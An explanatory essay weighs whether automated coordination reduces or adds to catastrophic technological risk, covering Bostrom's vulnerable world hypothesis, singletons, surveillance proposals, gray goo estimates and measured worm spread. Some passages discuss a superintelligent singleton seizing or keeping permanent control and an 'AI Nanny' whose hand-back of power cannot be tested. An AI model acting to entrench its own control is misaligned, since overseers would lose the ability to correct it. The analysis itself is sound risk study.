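# Does automated coordination reduce or create catastrophic technological risk?

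## Automated coordination and the two arguments about it

Automated coordination is the use of machines to make the actions of several parties fit together without a person approving each step. Power grids and stock exchanges already depend on it. Writers on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term prospects) disagree about whether the world needs much more of it. Some argue that certain technologies can do harm faster than people can notice it, agree on a response and carry it out, so only automatic systems could control those technologies. Others answer that such systems could themselves cause a catastrophe, especially a system with a single controller at the top.

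The dispute starts from a difference in speed between machines and people. On 25 January 2003 a computer worm, a program that copies itself between machines without human help, began to spread across the internet. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *Inside the Slammer Worm*, found that it infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Many sites blocked its traffic within the hour, which was fast for people but too late to limit the spread. By contrast, diplomats negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty for several years without reaching the consensus their rules required, and the United Nations General Assembly then adopted it by a vote on 10 September 1996. Thirty years later, it has still not entered into force, as Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026) notes. It needs ratification by 44 named states, and 35 have ratified it, according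 to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)*. The nine that have not include China, India, Russia and the United States.

But slow institutions can achieve a good deal before they finish. The states that signed the treaty comply with it anyway, according to Peace and Health Blog, and the treaty's own organisation, CTBTO (2026), credits the treaty and its verification system with helping to build a worldwide norm against nuclear tests. A fast threat may also give long notice, as the worm did, since Microsoft had released a repair for the flaw months before.

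### Coordination failure

A coordination failure is an outcome that is worse for every party than one they could have reached by acting together. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the example of a world in which nuclear weapons favour whoever fires first, because the attacker survives relatively unharmed and the other side is left in ruins. In the version below, two states, A and B, must each choose whether to hold fire or strike. The payoffs are only illustrative. Higher is better, and A's payoff comes first.

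| | B holds | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A strikes | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both states do best if both hold, but holding is wise only for a state that trusts the other to hold too. Let *p* be A's confidence that B will hold. Holding is then worth 4*p* points to A, and striking is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*. A therefore does better by holding only if *p* is above one half, and the same threshold applies to B's confidence in A. So a false radar return that pushes either side's confidence below one half can be enough to move both states from 4 points to 1, even if neither bears the other any ill will.

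Bostrom raises the possibility that a strike also brings some economic gain. Suppose this gain raises the lone attacker's payoff from 3 to 5. Striking would then be worth 1 + 4*p*, which is more than 4*p* at every level of trust. Better information about B's intentions, which could solve the problem in the original game, would not help here. A and B would need some way to bind themselves not to strike, or somebody else to bind them.

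Not every technological disaster has this structure. Bostrom separates out cases of bad luck, in which even well-coordinated parties would have misjudged a technology and gone ahead with it. A lone attacker who wants to cause destruction is another exception. Machines might detect and stop the attack, but an agreement among the other parties would not change what the attacker wants.

### Four functions and two scales

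A machine can take over up to four functions in an arrangement between several parties. It can *sense*, by collecting readings of what is going on. It can *decide*, which here means only that it turns readings into a choice by some rule, whether an engineer wrote the rule or a neural network learned it in training. It can *act*, for instance by opening a switch or blocking a connection. And it can *commit*, by carrying out a promise or threat that its maker made earlier, even if the maker would by then prefer to back down. An arrangement with this last function is called a commitment device, and A and B lack one in the version of the game where striking has a payoff of 5.

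Automated coordination, as the term is used here, requires several parties and at least some steps that no person approves. A household thermostat does not qualify because, although it senses, decides and acts, it coordinates nobody. Nor does a telephone line between two capitals, which may help them coordinate a great deal, because people at each end make the decisions.

Systems that qualify differ in two ways that are easily confused. The first is how much a person still decides. At one end of the scale, a person *approves* the machine's proposal before anything happens. In the middle, a person *can veto*, so the machine acts unless someone stops it. At the other end, the person is *absent*, and may have chosen the rule years ago. The middle position is unstable because a veto is useful only if the person has time to use it. The *reaction time* is the time needed to detect a threat, inform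 those who must act and make the response take effect. If an official needs five minutes to understand an alarm and the machine acts after thirty seconds, the official is effectively absent despite having a formal veto.

The other scale is how centralised the system is. At one end is centralised automated control, in which one system or chain of command can direct or stop all the others. At the other end, many separate systems follow shared rules and nobody directs them. Four cases show that a system's place on one scale does not determine its place on the other.

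| Case | What the machine does | The person's part | How central |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relay that sheds load on a power grid | Measures the grid's frequency and cuts off some customers if it falls too low | Absent during the emergency; engineers chose the threshold | Many devices, shared settings |
| Trading halt | Stops trading when a price moves too far | Absent when the halt begins; people can review it afterwards | One controller within an exchange, shared rules between exchanges |
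| Automatic retaliation system | Strikes back when its sensors report an attack | Absent, or a veto with very little time | One chain of command within a state, none between states |
| AI that monitors a treaty | Searches sensor data for violations and reports them | Approves: governments choose the response | One inspectorate, or many national systems |

The relay is about as automatic as a device can be, and there need be no centre for anyone to capture. An AI inspector that works for a single international body would be highly central, yet people would still take every decision about what to do with its findings. An objection to central control therefore leaves the relay untouched, and an objection to machines deciding on their own has little force against the inspector. (It has some. Governments that see only what the inspector reports have handed over part of the decision.)

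The retaliation system is harder to place because its classification depends on where one draws the boundary. Within one state, it is as centralised as anything in the table. If the boundary includes two hostile states, each with its own system, there is no centre, because the two machines respond to each other and neither government can switch off both. Commitment also matters most in this case, since the purpose of such a system is to carry out the threat automatically.

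### Catastrophe and the singleton

The Slammer worm disrupted flights and cash machines, but this harm was far smaller than what writers on this subject mean by *global catastrophe*. They mean harm on a world scale. Bostrom sets a threshold for what he calls civilisational devastation: the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts for over a decade. Fifteen per cent is more than a billion people today and, by Bostrom's comparison, more than double the share of the population killed by both world wars and the 1918 influenza combined. Worms, markets and grids provide evidence about how fast things go wrong and by what route, but much less about whether anything could go wrong on that scale.

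An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. It is usually graver than a global catastrophe, but it need not kill more people. A plague that killed a fifth of humanity would be a global catastrophe, but the survivors might recover fully. A world tyranny that could never fall might kill comparatively few people and still be an existential catastrophe, because it would close off nearly everything that people might otherwise have done. The distinction matters for the two arguments because automated systems are supposed to prevent mostly sudden destruction, while critics fear, among other harms, that these systems could make a bad situation permanent, which a count of deaths would miss.

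*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a *singleton*, the extreme case of central control, as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a tyranny, a superintelligent machine (one far more capable than any human being), or even a set of norms. Bostrom imagines a moral code that requires its followers to favour one another. Once enough people had joined and could recognise other followers, it would be in outsiders' interest to join as well. The code might then govern the world without a ruler.

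Bostrom groups these forms together because they can all solve global coordination problems. A singleton is not the same as centralised automated control, however. A national grid with one master computer has centralised automated control but is not a singleton, while the self-enforcing code would be a singleton even though it sits at the decentralised end of the scale. Spreading power across many systems therefore does not guarantee that anyone can later change the rules, because rules that enforce themselves well enough may be impossible to escape even when there is no ruler to overthrow.

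### The necessity argument

The argument in favour of automation has four premises.

1. Some technologies can cause a catastrophe faster than people can detect the danger, agree on a response and act.
2. Slower measures, taken beforehand, cannot prevent this.
3. Automated systems can detect the danger and stop it reliably.
4. Those systems add less risk than they remove.

The conclusion is that people can govern such technologies only through automated coordination, and that they should use it. Premises 1 to 3 support the claim that nothing else would work. Without premise 4, there would be no reason to think automated coordination is better than leaving the technologies ungoverned.

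Bostrom supports premise 1 by pointing out that holdouts and domestic opposition can delay an international agreement for decades, while the warning before a newly discovered danger might in a bad case be hours or days. This point is part of his wider hypothesis that some level of technology would devastate civilisation by default, which he treats as an open question. Premise 1 is also open, because there are real examples of harm happening faster than people could respond, but none yet of a catastrophe doing so.

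Premise 2 gets less attention than it should. Slammer is a good illustration of premise 1, and Moore and colleagues concluded from it that worm defences had to be automatic. Yet a slow measure would have worked. If the owners of the 75,000 or more infected machines had installed Microsoft's repair, the worm would have had nowhere to go. A defender of the argument can reply that they did not install it, and that a remedy which people predictably neglect is not much of a remedy. That is a fair reply, but it replaces "cannot prevent" with "will not prevent in practice", and the weaker claim leaves more room for other answers. One could make owners liable for the damage, or have the repairs install themselves. (Self-installing repairs are automation too, though of a kind that leaves people weeks to test each one before it goes out.)

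Even if all four premises are true, they support only automated coordination. The case for centralised automated control needs a further premise, that many systems following shared rules would not be enough. Bostrom offers some support for this premise. He argues that if one malicious release of a pathogen could kill billions, it would be unacceptable for even one state to go without safeguards. This shows that safeguards must reach everywhere, but not that one agency must run them, since a shared standard might also reach everywhere.

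### The danger argument

The opposing argument also has four premises.

1. Automated systems make errors.
2. Links between systems spread those errors.
3. Central control makes an error common to every system under it.
4. Somebody can seize the control, or it can become permanent.

The conclusion is that automated coordination, especially when it is centralised, is itself a source of catastrophe.

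How far errors spread depends largely on *tight coupling*, a link so direct that a fault in one part reaches the next before anyone can step in. Two retaliation systems that monitor each other are tightly coupled even though their builders never connected them. Premise 3 concerns *common-cause failure*, in which many units fail at once because they share a component, a rule or a controller. Central control is the most obvious way to produce it, but a thousand independent relays with the same flawed setting would also fail together. The literature calls the permanence in premise 4 *lock-in*, meaning that opponents of a state of affairs can no longer change it, even when it proves bad.

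Errors and their spread are therefore a problem for any automated system, whoever controls it. Seizure is mainly a problem for central control, because a system with no centre offers less to seize. The other two dangers are worst under central control, but a shared flaw or automatically enforced rules can cause them without it.

Bostrom's work contributes much to the necessity argument, but it also provides material for this one. He observes that when a single state adopts a ruinous system, rivals overtake it, some of its people leave, and its neighbours offer a better model. With a singleton, "all the eggs are in one basket", so a bad one would face none of these corrections.

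### Where the arguments meet

The two arguments are, for the most part, compatible. A person can accept that some dangers move too fast for human response and also that automatic defences fail, spread their failures and attract people who want to seize control of them. The arguments conflict only over premise 4 of the necessity argument, which is that the systems add less risk than they remove. Suppose that over some period an ungoverned technology has a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that an automated system would stop nine such catastrophes in ten. That leaves a 0.2 per cent chance. If the system itself has a 1 per cent chance of causing an equally bad catastrophe, the total risk is about 1.2 per cent and the system is worth having. If its own chance is 3 per cent, the total is about 3.2 per cent and it is not. The danger argument, as stated, establishes only that the system's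 own risk is above zero, whereas defeating the case for automation requires evidence that this risk is too high.

The chance of a controller causing a catastrophe may be low for a relay whose worst mistake is an unnecessary local blackout, and high for a machine that can launch missiles. It may also be tolerable for many separate systems but not for one system with authority over all of them. The necessity argument could therefore be right about speed, and the danger argument about how much to connect and whom to put in charge. The calculation also assumes that a catastrophe caused by the controller would be as bad as one caused by the technology. If people could recover from the technological disaster but the controller threatened lock-in, a much smaller chance of the controller going wrong would be enough to make it the greater risk.

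Both arguments could be right about the same technology. Automation might be the only way to govern it, yet be more dangerous than the technology itself. The remaining options would then be to delay the technology or not develop it. Bostrom thinks that giving up technological progress in general is hopeless, but he allows that it can make sense to forgo particularly dangerous lines of work.

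## The case for worldwide automated prevention

An early proposal for a worldwide automatic defence concerned microscopic machines. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler described assemblers, devices that would build objects molecule by molecule. An assembler able to copy itself could multiply as bacteria do, and Drexler warned that a tough one that fed on living things might destroy the biosphere within days. Writers on nanotechnology came to call this the gray goo problem, though nobody has yet built such an assembler.

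Drexler's remedy was the *active shield*, a population of equally small machines that would spread through the environment and destroy dangerous replicators, much as white blood cells destroy bacteria. People would design the shield but could not approve each of its attacks. Its units would share a design and need no central controller. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a later survey of the subject, his book was the first to discuss safeguards for molecular-scale replicators. A contributor to Nanotechnology Now (2004) called the shield "seemingly suicidal" and suggested a "superswarm" instead, while admitting that this was insane in its own way. The shield would be a second worldwide population of destructive machines, and any flaw in their shared design would be present in all of them.

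Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, worked out how quickly replicators could consume the living world. He starts with a machine of about 70 million atoms that copies itself in about 100 seconds. It would weigh some 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg, while the carbon in all living things weighs about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ kg. If the population doubles every 100 seconds, its mass in kilograms after *t* seconds is

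M(*t*) = 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ × 2^(*t*/100)

and the machines need about 109 doublings, or three hours, to take up all the carbon. There would be very little warning. Ten doublings before the end they would hold only a thousandth of the carbon, and 17 minutes would remain.

Physical limits make the real process much slower. Replicators drifting on the wind at 10 metres a second would take about 23 days to reach the far side of the globe, although an attacker could shorten this by releasing them in many places at once. Heat is a harder limit to overcome. Freitas assumes that processing a kilogram of material gives off about 100 megajoules, so converting the whole biosphere, about 5 × 10¹⁵ kg, would release 5 × 10²³ joules. Over three hours, the heat output would average about 260 times the sunlight that falls on the Earth. To keep the warming down to 4°C, roughly the level that he thought climate scientists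 would notice at once, the machines could give off only about 10¹⁶ watts. At that rate the conversion would take 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 19 months, close to Freitas's own estimate of about 20.

Freitas concludes that vigilant monitoring could catch every case he examined early enough for a defence to work. This supports automated sensing, since nobody could watch the whole Earth for stray heat without instruments. It is weaker support for automated action, because people could make many of the decisions in twenty months, whereas the Slammer worm needed only ten minutes. There would be less time if the replicators ate only a tenth of the biosphere, which they could do in about two months with the same warming. Freitas also thought it highly unlikely that anyone would build such a replicator by accident, because the design would take long and deliberate effort. If he is right, the risk depends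 mainly on who might want to make one and how many people could.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares technological invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes the fact that nobody has drawn one yet to luck, not careful policy. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it.

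Bostrom's main illustration is "easy nukes". The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and a bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom supposes instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard could not keep this quiet, because to persuade his colleagues not to publish he would have to tell them why. A government could close its physics departments, but some of the dismissed physicists would work out the reason, as would scientists abroad. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but not all of them. Sooner or later hundreds of people would each destroy a city, some out of hatred, some for ransom and some out of curiosity.

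The *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. This condition, which he takes to be the present one, has three features:

1. States cannot reliably stop an individual or small group from doing something highly illegal.
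2. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when states think their vital security is at stake.
3. People and states have widely varying motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom then distinguishes four types of vulnerability.

| Type | His example | Source of the danger |
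|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy nukes | Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction |
| 2a | Safe first strike | A few powerful actors have reason to cause it |
| 2b | Worse global warming | Very many people each gain by doing a little damage |
| 0 | Surprising strangelets | A technology has a hidden hazard that careful people miss |

A weapon that does more harm per use can threaten civilisation even if it is harder to make. If a bomb took five semi-skilled people a year to build, most cities would probably survive. If the same effort produced a pathogen that could kill billions from a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years. He also imagines a worse version of global warming, in which the temperature rises by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C, though no single emitter does much harm. Another scenario involves strangelets, hypothetical particles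 that a physics experiment might create and that would convert ordinary matter, and eventually the planet, into something else. Physicists consider this extremely improbable, but calculations can be wrong. The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 yielded 15 megatons, when scientists had predicted 6, and at most 8.

### Why only policing and governance remain

The hypothesis does not imply that civilization is doomed, because it applies only if technology keeps advancing and the default condition persists. In principle, there are therefore four ways to avoid catastrophe: restrict technology, change people's motives, build extremely effective policing, or establish effective global governance. Bostrom thinks a general halt to technological development is hopeless, and that it would itself be a catastrophe because it would mean permanent stagnation.

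He thinks that changing motives would achieve surprisingly little against small groups. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many attackers a future catastrophe would require. It might take one or thousands, and he treats each power of ten as about equally likely. Halving the number of attackers prevents a catastrophe only if the number required lies between the new total and the old one, a range of about 0.3 powers of ten. If the uncertainty covers three powers of ten, halving removes about 0.3/3, or 10 per cent, of the risk. If the uncertainty covers six, halving removes about 5 per cent.

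By the same reasoning, ordinary good policing would not be enough for Bostrom's argument, although he does not work it out this way. A force that stops nine attacks in ten cuts the number of successful attackers by a factor of ten. On the assumptions just used, that removes only between a sixth and a third of the risk. To remove nearly all of it, the force might have to stop 999 attacks in 1,000, or many more.

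Bostrom also considers secrecy, control of materials, deterrence and greater caution, each of which can help with particular dangers. For biological weapons, he suggests background checks in some laboratories and a few closely monitored companies making DNA to order, so that customers need not own the machines. He thinks none of these measures is a general remedy, because secrets get out, a future weapon might need only common materials, and punishment does not deter people who are willing to die.

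This leaves policing to deal with individuals and global governance to deal with states, and some dangers would require both. Bostrom wants "general" protection, which would cover inventions that nobody has yet thought of. If people knew which inventions to fear, a more limited measure might be enough for each, and the case for watching everyone would be weaker.

In Bostrom's argument, automation matters mainly for policing, because there are too many people for other people to watch. His other remedy needs less of it. A world body could forbid nuclear weapons and send human inspectors to check, with no more automation than inspectors use now. Bostrom also says that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, one dominant superpower could impose the necessary measures on everyone else, which would be central control with people in charge.

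### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what very intensive policing might look like. A panopticon is a prison in which a guard can watch any inmate at any time. In Bostrom's version, whose parts have deliberately Orwellian names, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted audio and video, and algorithms classify what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other clues. The algorithms also blur intimate parts of the body, and can hide faces until investigators need to see them.

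When the algorithms detect something suspicious, they send the recording to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer may ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or may send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. A wearer who ignores repeated warnings is arrested. Other people and algorithms watch the officers for abuses.

Machines would therefore collect and sort the data, and people would decide whom to confront. A person would approve every intervention, but nobody would review the far more numerous cases that the machines did not flag. False alarms would also determine how many innocent people the officers had to question. Bostrom expects that, after easy nukes had ruined a few great cities, the public would accept imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

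He estimates that if the cost of monitoring one person for a year fell to around $140, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. When he published this in 2019, there were about 7.7 billion people, so the total would have been about $1.08 trillion. His claim narrowly fails at market exchange rates, because world output was then roughly $88 trillion and the share about 1.2 per cent. It holds if one adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries, which raises output to roughly $135 trillion and reduces the share to 0.8 per cent. Since then, the world economy has grown faster in money terms than the population has, and the share is now close to 1 per cent even at market rates.

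The calculation shows that the world could afford the system at $140 a head, but not that anyone could build it for that amount. If the entire $140 went on officers who cost $14,000 a year each, with nothing left for tags or computing, there would be one officer for every hundred people. A hundred people produce 876,000 hours of recordings a year, and an officer who works 1,800 hours could watch about 0.2% of them. The price is therefore plausible only if algorithms do almost all of the watching, and do it well.

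Even a perfect Panopticon would not prevent many of the dangers on Bostrom's list. It could do little about hidden hazards, because the people who run a disastrous experiment are not concealing anything. It is also mostly irrelevant to global warming, since emissions build up slowly and governments can penalise polluters afterwards. States still need to agree on the rules. Bostrom allows that it could help with some dangers that have many small contributors, such as a violent mob that kills anyone who refuses to join it. A state's power over its own citizens does not remove its temptation to strike first against another state. Bostrom thinks stronger domestic control could just as easily make such conflicts worse, because the bloodiest wars have depended on the power of modern states to tax, conscript and spread propaganda.

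Governments would also need to have the surveillance system ready before a threat appears, perhaps on standby. The system would take many years to build, and a blogger might explain without warning how to turn a laboratory's latest result into a weapon. Bostrom admits that having the system ready means accepting some risk of what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". He suggests requiring several independent parties to consent before it can operate, but leaves open whether this is achievable in practice.

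Bostrom offers a reason in favour of worldwide surveillance but stops short of calling for it, although critics have often read the paper as a plea. The strength of that reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. Bostrom leaves the hypothesis open, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He largely sets aside the downsides of surveillance because they are already well known, and warns readers not to conclude that he thinks they are weak. A government that wanted to act on the argument would still have to weigh those downsides.

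### From surveillance to a friendly superintelligence

Torres (2019), in *Superintelligence and the future of governance*, accepts the danger from small groups but denies that ordinary states could police it. Dual-use technologies, which serve both peaceful and destructive purposes, are giving private groups powers of attack they have never had. Some scholars therefore want states to become somewhat less liberal and watch their citizens more closely. But Torres argues that the same spread of power also weakens the state's ability to enforce its laws, on which this remedy would depend. A group that could destroy a city, for example, might threaten to do so if the police came near.

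Torres thinks the only escape that currently looks plausible is a "supersingleton", a singleton run by a friendly superintelligence. It would rest on a new social contract made after machines surpass human intelligence. Torres concludes that researchers should prioritize the control problem, which is how to ensure that such a machine would benefit people.

Bostrom thinks that states' power to monitor people is growing quickly, at least in the physical world, though encryption makes the trend less clear online. Torres, by contrast, thinks that new weapons are eroding states' power to enforce anything. Both could be true for a time, and the outcome depends on whether surveillance or weapons advance faster. Ordinary states may be able to run something like the Panopticon if surveillance does. Even if weapons advance faster and surveillance fails, a supersingleton may not be the only escape,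 because control of materials or better physical defences might work. A supersingleton would also have to arrive before the dangerous capabilities spread and be friendly from the start, so it would add to the danger if nobody solved the control problem in time.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had proposed a more limited machine in 2012, in *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity Until It's Better Understood?* His "AI Nanny" would be only somewhat more intelligent than people, and it would hold back dangerous technologies, including more powerful AI, until people understood them better. It would have strong inhibitions against changing its own goals or rapidly increasing its intelligence, and it would have to hand over control within a fixed period, for which he suggested 200 years. But it would still have worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots, so while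 it lasted it would be as centralised as anything Torres describes. Its makers also could not test in advance the mechanism meant to make it give up control.

### Replies to the argument

Probably hardly anyone wants to destroy civilisation, but the risk also depends on how many people could. If *n* people have the means, and each independently has a chance *q* of carrying out an attack in a given year, the chance of at least one attack that year is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. When *q* is one in a million, this chance is about 0.1 per cent with a thousand capable people and 63 per cent with a million. With ten million, an attack is practically certain.

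Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would mean over 8,000 people today. He also points out that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons. Neither came close to causing a global catastrophe, which suggests that destruction on that scale is currently much harder to achieve than to want. This is consistent with the hypothesis, which concerns a future technology that would remove the difficulty. The small number of people with the motive is reassuring only while few people have the means, and during that time it makes sense to screen the people who have them.

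Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, observes that the usual methods cannot test whether any such technology exists. The space of possible technologies is too large to explore, and even inventing one catastrophic device would not show that catastrophe had been almost inevitable. A technology's danger also depends on its surroundings. Fire, for example, is far less of a threat in a town with a fire brigade. Nielsen calls a rough opposite of Bostrom's view the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that such capabilities are extremely unlikely to appear, and he places a range of positions between the two.

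Nielsen nevertheless takes Bostrom's hypothesis seriously. He imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and deserts of magnesium sand. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire, because carbon dioxide smothers ordinary flames. But magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide, so a strong spark and a little oxygen might set the whole surface alight, and nobody would suspect this until they knew a good deal of chemistry. Although he has not done the detailed calculations, the example is a fair answer to anyone who thinks that not having found a black ball is good evidence that none exists.

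In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects that Bostrom treats invention as a random draw. Because technologies depend on other technologies, Ćirković argues, people could map the possibilities, identify the dangerous ones and leave them alone. He compares this to a mechanic, who can find a fault among thousands of car parts that would defeat an untrained driver, because the mechanic has a mental map of how the parts fit together. He accepts that mapping technologies is hard, but puts the burden of proof on those who call it impossible. That does little to support his proposal, since nobody can rely on a map until forecasters have produced a useful one.

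A good map might also help people who want to do harm. Nielsen recalls that the weapons designer Ted Taylor told the writer John McPhee there was a very simple way to make a crude nuclear bomb. Taylor held back the details, but a physicist who read the interview worked out the design. The difficulty of getting plutonium protected the public. Still, a map could be useful without being complete or public. Bostrom advises against work on laser isotope separation, a method that could make weapons-grade uranium easier to produce, so he evidently thinks people can recognise some dangers in advance. People have less need for a remedy that covers everything if they can recognise more of these dangers.

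Surveillance could also create some of the attackers it is supposed to catch. Ćirković claims that totalitarian regimes and ideologies radicalise a significant part of the apocalyptic residual. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. Oppression does turn some people to violence, but Ćirković's central case is fictional, and he does not measure the effect's size.

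Defenders of surveillance can answer that its net effect depends on how many attackers it creates and how many it stops. If it multiplies the number of attackers by *k* but stops a share *s* of them, the number who succeed changes by a factor of *k*(1 − *s*). A system that stops 90 per cent of attackers therefore reduces successful attacks unless it makes attackers at least ten times as numerous, while one that stops only half increases them if it more than doubles the number of attackers. Ćirković's objection is strongest against surveillance that is harsh but misses many attackers, as was the case in many historical police states.

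It might not apply to every kind of surveillance, because people may resent informers and prison camps much more than cameras. Nielsen is surprised by how little harm Apple, Google, Microsoft and America's National Security Agency seem to have done to individuals, given that they know more about most people than the East German secret police did. But these organisations are not trying to stop 999 of every 1,000 attackers. Nielsen wonders whether engineers could design "provably beneficial surveillance", with very strong guarantees for liberty and privacy, but he does not yet have a design.

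The remaining reply is that open societies may find defences faster. Thousands of researchers who choose their own problems might develop a vaccine or a better mask sooner than researchers under inspectors who can stop any suspicious work, including work on the defence. Suppose a weapon appears ten years before the defence against it and brings a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe each year. The chance of avoiding catastrophe until the defence arrives is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent. If research went twice as fast, the gap would be five years and the chance would rise to 59 per cent.

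A defender of surveillance will answer that a defence protects people only once they have it. If supplying everyone takes another five years, and faster research does not shorten that time, doubling the speed of research cuts the dangerous period from 15 years to 10. The chance of survival then rises from 21 per cent to only 35 per cent, and the weapon also arrives sooner. Some weapons may have no adequate defence, as Bostrom says may be true of nuclear ones. Where a defence is possible, he accepts that the vulnerability ends once the defence is affordable, so surveillance might in principle be necessary only until then. But he also quotes Julian Sanchez's 2013 warning that an architecture of surveillance, once in place, would be difficult to dismantle.

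## When harm spreads faster than people can respond

Premise 1 of the necessity argument is that some technologies can cause a catastrophe faster than people can respond. "Faster" can refer to how quickly an incident unfolds or how quickly a technology develops, and people often conflate the two. An incident, such as a computer worm, may unfold in minutes, too fast for a human to decide anything. A technology develops over months or years, which leaves time for many decisions but may still be too quick for a legislature or a treaty conference. A machine that reacts in seconds might stop a worm, but it would do much less about the delay when a parliament takes three years to pass a law.

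### How fast a worm spreads

Worms are the best-measured fast incidents, because infected machines send out probes that researchers can count. A worm of the simplest kind picks internet addresses at random and tries to infect whatever it finds there. If *i* is the share of vulnerable machines that it has infected, the share grows at the rate

d*i*/d*t* = β*i*(1 − *i*)

where β is the number of vulnerable machines that one infected machine finds per unit of time at the start. While *i* is small, the growth is exponential and the number of infected machines doubles every 0.69/β. Later, more and more probes reach machines that already have the worm, and the spread slows down. Epidemiologists use the same equation for diseases.

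The ratio of infected to uninfected machines, *i*/(1 − *i*), doubles at a constant interval throughout, so the time to reach any level of infection is easy to calculate. Code Red, a worm that attacked Microsoft web servers in July 2001, infected almost 360,000 machines in fourteen hours. If it began with one machine, the ratio started at about 1 to 360,000. When a tenth of the machines are infected, the ratio is 1 to 9. That is 40,000 times higher, and reaching it takes 15.3 doublings. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, by Moore, Paxson and colleagues, gives a doubling time of about 37 minutes for Code Red and 8.5 seconds for Slammer in its first minute.

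| | Code Red (2001) | Slammer (2003) |
|---|---|---|
| Machines infected | Almost 360,000 | At least 75,000 |
| Early doubling time | 37 minutes | 8.5 seconds |
| Time to infect a tenth, by the equation | 9.4 hours | 1 minute 51 seconds |
| Time to infect nine tenths, by the equation | 13.3 hours | 2 minutes 45 seconds |

The last figure for Code Red fits the fourteen hours the worm took, but the last figure for Slammer is probably too low. After about three minutes, Slammer was sending 55 million probes a second, and its growth slowed because many networks had no capacity left. Gaps in monitoring mean researchers can say only that it reached nine tenths of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. The estimate for the first tenth is more reliable because Slammer reached that point before the networks filled up.

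Nobody knows exactly how many machines were vulnerable to Slammer, but twice as many would have lengthened its spread by only one doubling, or 8.5 seconds. The number of machines infected at the start has a much larger effect. Security researchers had already warned that an attacker could collect a list of targets in advance. If Code Red had begun with 10,000 machines, it would have reached a tenth of its victims in about an hour and a quarter, rather than the nine hours in the table. Most of those nine hours passed while the worm was still too rare for most people to notice.

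Slammer spread faster than Code Red mainly because it was smaller and did not have to connect to each address and wait for a reply, as Code Red did. It fitted into a single packet of 404 bytes, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its connection allowed. The researchers saw one machine send 26,000 a second, and they thought other worms with a small payload could use similar methods. Slammer infections doubled about 260 times faster than Code Red infections had eighteen months earlier, so a defence that was quick enough for one worm could be far too slow for the next.

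### What it would have taken to contain Code Red

In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore, Shannon and colleagues asked how effective a defence would have to be to contain such worms. They set aside patching vulnerable machines because they thought it too slow to help during an outbreak. Writing and testing a patch usually takes days. After Code Red, it took sixteen days for most machines to be patched, and thousands were still unpatched after six weeks. The researchers instead simulated blocking the worm's traffic in the network, varying the reaction time, the method of blocking and the share of the internet that took part.

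The researchers compared two methods of containing a computer worm. *Blacklisting* drops all traffic from machines known to be infected, so the list needs a new entry for every victim. *Content filtering* drops any packet that contains a known signature of the worm, so one signature works against every copy, unless the worm rewrites itself as it spreads. The simulated worm sent ten probes a second from each infected machine and had 360,000 possible victims. Because outbreaks vary a good deal by chance, the researchers designed for a bad case that only one run in twenty would exceed. After four hours without any defence, the worm had infected 55 per cent of its possible victims on average, and 80 per cent in the bad case.

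If every machine took part and received each warning at once, blacklisting kept the worm to 1 per cent of potential victims only when the reaction time was under 20 minutes. Content filtering could take two hours. An earlier slide from CAIDA, the internet research group to which some of the authors belonged, gives limits of 25 minutes and three hours for a looser target of 10 per cent. Accepting ten times as many infections gives blacklisting only five more minutes, because infected machines not yet on the list keep infecting others.

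Faster worms leave less time to react. At 100 probes a second, holding infections to 10 per cent required blacklisting to start within 3 minutes or filtering within 18. At 1,000 probes a second, even filtering had to start within 2 minutes. The paper concluded that defences would have to be automatic and act within minutes, but the Slammer worm then showed that minutes might be too long.

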